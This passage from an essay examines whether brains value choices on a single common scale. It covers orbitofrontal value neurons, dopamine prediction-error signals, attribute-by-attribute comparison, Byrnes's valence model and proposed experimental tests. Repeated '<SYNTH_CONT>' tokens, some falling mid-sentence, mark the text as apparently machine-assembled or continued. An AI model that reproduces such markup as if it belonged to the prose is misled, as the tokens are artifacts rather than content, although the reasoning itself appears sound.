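In 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz had found neurons in the same area whose responses did depend on the menu. These neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Later studies found that neurons that track a juice's value adjust to the range of values on offer.

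Suppose the neurons for each juice fire between 0 and 20 times a second, and one drop of the preferred juice is worth two drops of the other. If the experimenter offers up to four drops of the preferred juice and up to eight of the other, one preferred drop produces a rate of 5, and so do two drops of the other. If the experimenter then raises the maximum for the preferred juice to eight drops, one preferred drop produces a rate of only 2.5, the same as one drop of the other. A comparison of the raw rates would now value those two drops equally.

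*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that monkeys' preferences stayed the same when the range of values on offer changed. Neurons adjust their firing rates to that range, and the paper concludes that the brain corrects for this somewhere in the decision circuit. So firing rates aren't on a common scale without that correction, just as care and speed aren't until somebody chooses the units.

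In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta and colleagues used this adjustment to test whether the neurons affect choices. If a weak electric current raises every firing rate by 2.5, and both juices are offered in amounts of up to eight drops, the effect is equivalent to adding one drop of each. The extra drop of the preferred juice is worth more, so the current should shift choices towards the juice with the wider range of values, and it did. Stronger currents disrupted choices instead. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) found that weak stimulation could also disrupt the comparison without altering the values of the offers.

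This is much better evidence than a correlation, because it suggests that the rest of the monkey's brain treats these firing rates as amounts of value. But it concerns two juices, which are unusually easy to compare.

Experiments that silence the area in rodents have given conflicting results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found that silencing the middle part did not change rats' choices, and an earlier experiment on the outer part had the same result. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), silencing the outer part severely disrupted choices between juices. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed parts of both this area and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in learning and action, to make economic choices. Zhou, Gardner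 and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals do not need the area when they have experienced the values directly, and suggest that it represents the structure of a task. A task representation would often include value, which might explain why the recordings show value signals there.

### Choosing without a value for each option

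Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain does not usually compute the worth of each option in a common currency, though they allow that it can when necessary. They also say they know of no model in this field in which the brain uses only an ordinal scale, which the commenter who replied to Byrnes thought would be enough.

One objection is that neurons that seem to represent value may instead identify the options. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relationship with value. If the neurons were identifying juices, an experiment with only three juices could still produce this pattern by chance.

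When a monkey sees its options one at a time, the neural response to the second reflects the difference between the two values. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) is one study that found this. A difference is the result of a comparison, so it can't show what the brain compared. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, monkeys also choose less accurately when they see two juices one after the other than when they see both at once, and they tend to favour the second.

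People can also choose without computing a total for each option. Hayden and Niv cite experiments in which people could uncover facts about their options one at a time. Participants tended to check one attribute across all the options rather than learn everything about one option before moving to the next. Someone looking for a flat might compare the rents, then the sizes, and take the flat that is best on the most attributes.

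A brain that adds up the differences between two plans on each attribute will make the same choices as one that computes a total for each plan, so researchers can't tell the two methods apart from choices alone. If plan A is 3 points gentler than plan B but 4 points slower, B wins by 1 point, just as it does when B's total is 12 and A's is 11.

An animal that compares options one attribute at a time can make circular choices if it gives large differences disproportionate weight. Suppose it scores three feeding sites on food, safety and nearness, giving (1, 2, 4) for the first, (4, 1, 2) for the second and (2, 4, 1) for the third. All three total 7. If it squares each difference before adding up the gains and losses, the second site beats the first by 9 to 5, the third beats the second by 9 to 5, and the first beats the third by 9 to 5. The animal can choose between any two sites, but giving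 each site a single score cannot reproduce all three choices.

Honeybees choose a nest site through a different kind of contest. Possible sites differ in about 20 respects, and each scout checks only three or four of these, not very accurately. Scouts that like a site recruit others, and the sites compete for supporters until the swarm settles on one. Better sites gain more supporters, so an experimenter might mistake the number of supporters for a single value that the swarm used to decide, when it is a result of the contest. The swarm does still use numbers, because the scouts' own signals are numbers too.

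Hayden and Niv prefer the view that the brain learns directly what to do. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. One standard learning method may end with action strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but the strengths don't show that the fourth was just as good or that the second was better than the first.

An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in 2015 fits this picture. People learned which of two options won money more often, and which of two others lost money less often. The researchers then paired the worse option from the first pair with the better option from the second. People tended to choose the option that sometimes lost money over the one that sometimes won it. This would not happen if their brains had stored what each option was worth, but it might if they had learned "choose this"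 and "avoid that". It might also happen if the brain stores values but adjusts them to each context, so the result is stronger evidence against a scale that stays the same across contexts than against values in general.

The learning method in the juice example still needs a single prediction error, as in Byrnes's argument about learning. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that models that learn this way assume a common scale for rewards. Their case is therefore stronger against giving each option a number than against using a single signal for learning.

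### Do dopamine neurons send one signal?

Dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release widely across the brain, is the obvious candidate for a single learning signal. The firing of many dopamine neurons in monkeys changes as a prediction error should. In the 1990s Schultz and colleagues found that these neurons fire more when juice arrives unexpectedly, hardly respond when the monkey fully expects it, and fire less when expected juice fails to arrive.

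In 2019 Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded from individual dopamine neurons while mice ran through a virtual maze. Different neurons responded to the mouse's position, its speed or what it saw, but their responses to the reward at the end were much more alike. Rachel Lee and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron may compare the same reward with a prediction based on a different feature of the situation. On that account, the neurons' signals differ, but the reward used to compute them is still a single number.

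In 2025, Paul Masset and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards at different rates. Suppose a mouse can have 8 drops of reward in one second or 12 drops in three, and one neuron has a discount factor of 0.9 per second while another has 0.5. The discounted values of the two options are 7.2 and 8.7 for the first neuron, and 4 and 1.5 for the second, so the neurons rank the options in opposite ways. Together, the two neurons' values form a vector. The brain could combine them into one number, but the recordings don't show that it does.

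Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported a dopamine signal in one part of the striatum that reflected how much a mouse's movement differed from what the mouse usually did in that situation. The signal had little to do with reward, and their evidence suggests that it helps mice turn repeated actions into habits. The brain therefore has at least one way of learning what to do that doesn't depend on how well things turned out.

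### A single signal for keeping or dropping a thought

In Byrnes's 2023 post on valence, the brain gives each thought a single number. One part of the brain comes up with a thought, such as "I could open the window". Many learned predictors, perhaps hundreds, each estimate one thing about it, such as whether it will lead to a sweet taste or to tears. Innate circuits combine these predictions with signals such as pain and hunger, and send out one signal, which Byrnes calls valence. A thought with positive valence stays and may lead to action, while the brain drops a thought with negative valence and tries another.

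Byrnes compares valence to the signal that goes from the spinal cord to a muscle. Many systems contribute to that signal, but it completely controls what the muscle does. Evidence that the brain keeps separate predictions for many things is therefore compatible with this account. The dopamine signal for habits is also compatible with it, because Byrnes expects the brain to have narrower learning systems alongside the main one, for example for controlling movement.

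The comparison of plans happens in sequence. Someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and keeps the second thought only if it seems better than the first. Byrnes suspects that this evolved from something like the way bacteria swim. A bacterium swims straight while things improve and turns in a random direction when they get worse, so it doesn't need a list of directions with a score for each.

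The brain could assign a number, or valence, to each thought, as Byrnes describes, and still have no stable ranking of plans. Byrnes gives the example of someone with mixed feelings about the gym, who likes the thought of keeping a New Year's resolution but dislikes the thought of a loud, cold, smelly room. If these thoughts have valences of 3 and −1, and the thought of going to a café has a valence of 1, the person will go to the gym or the café depending on which aspect of the gym comes to mind.

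How a person divides up the options can also affect what they choose. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who has given up her religion but still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans a meal. She may choose a different dinner than if she had asked "spicy or not?", even if she likes every dish exactly as much as before.

Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If somebody does something unpleasant, something about it must have motivated them, if only getting it over with. Used this way, valence is close to a score that an observer assigns after the choice. But Byrnes also claims that valence is a real signal that particular neurons carry, which could turn out to be false. He thinks that in very simple animals it is roughly the combined firing of a group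 of dopamine neurons, and that this is still nearly true of mammals, with many caveats.

### Telling a scale from a contest

Finding neurons that predict the choice doesn't show that the brain compares options on a single scale, because any process that selects one option must contain something that predicts the selection. Hayden and Niv propose testing whether the signal is additive. If two pictures each promise 0.1 ml of juice, the response to both together, the first time they appear as a pair, should match the response to a picture that promises 0.2 ml. The signal should also stay the same when the experimenter causes an option to be chosen more often without making it more valuable, for example by drawing attention to it. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested the first prediction, and they report that, contrary to the second, activity in areas associated with value does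 change.

A neuron that only measured the total amount of juice would pass the first test, so a better test would use different drinks. Suppose a monkey values one drop of apple juice as much as three drops of water, and stimulating certain neurons makes a third drink worth one more drop of apple juice. If the brain values all the drinks on one scale, the same stimulation should also make the third drink worth three more drops of water. If the brain instead compares drinks attribute by attribute, or compares each pair separately, the third drink might gain a lot of value relative to apple juice and none relative to water.

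Researchers can also adapt the small-improvement test for animals, whose choices are noisy. An animal that compares options on a single scale should choose one option steadily more often as the amount of it rises. If the animal can't rank the options over some range of amounts and picks at random, that frequency should stay flat across the range. Monkeys' choices between juices follow a smooth S-shaped curve, with no obvious flat stretch. Gaps in ranking seem more likely between goods that have less in common, such as food and company.
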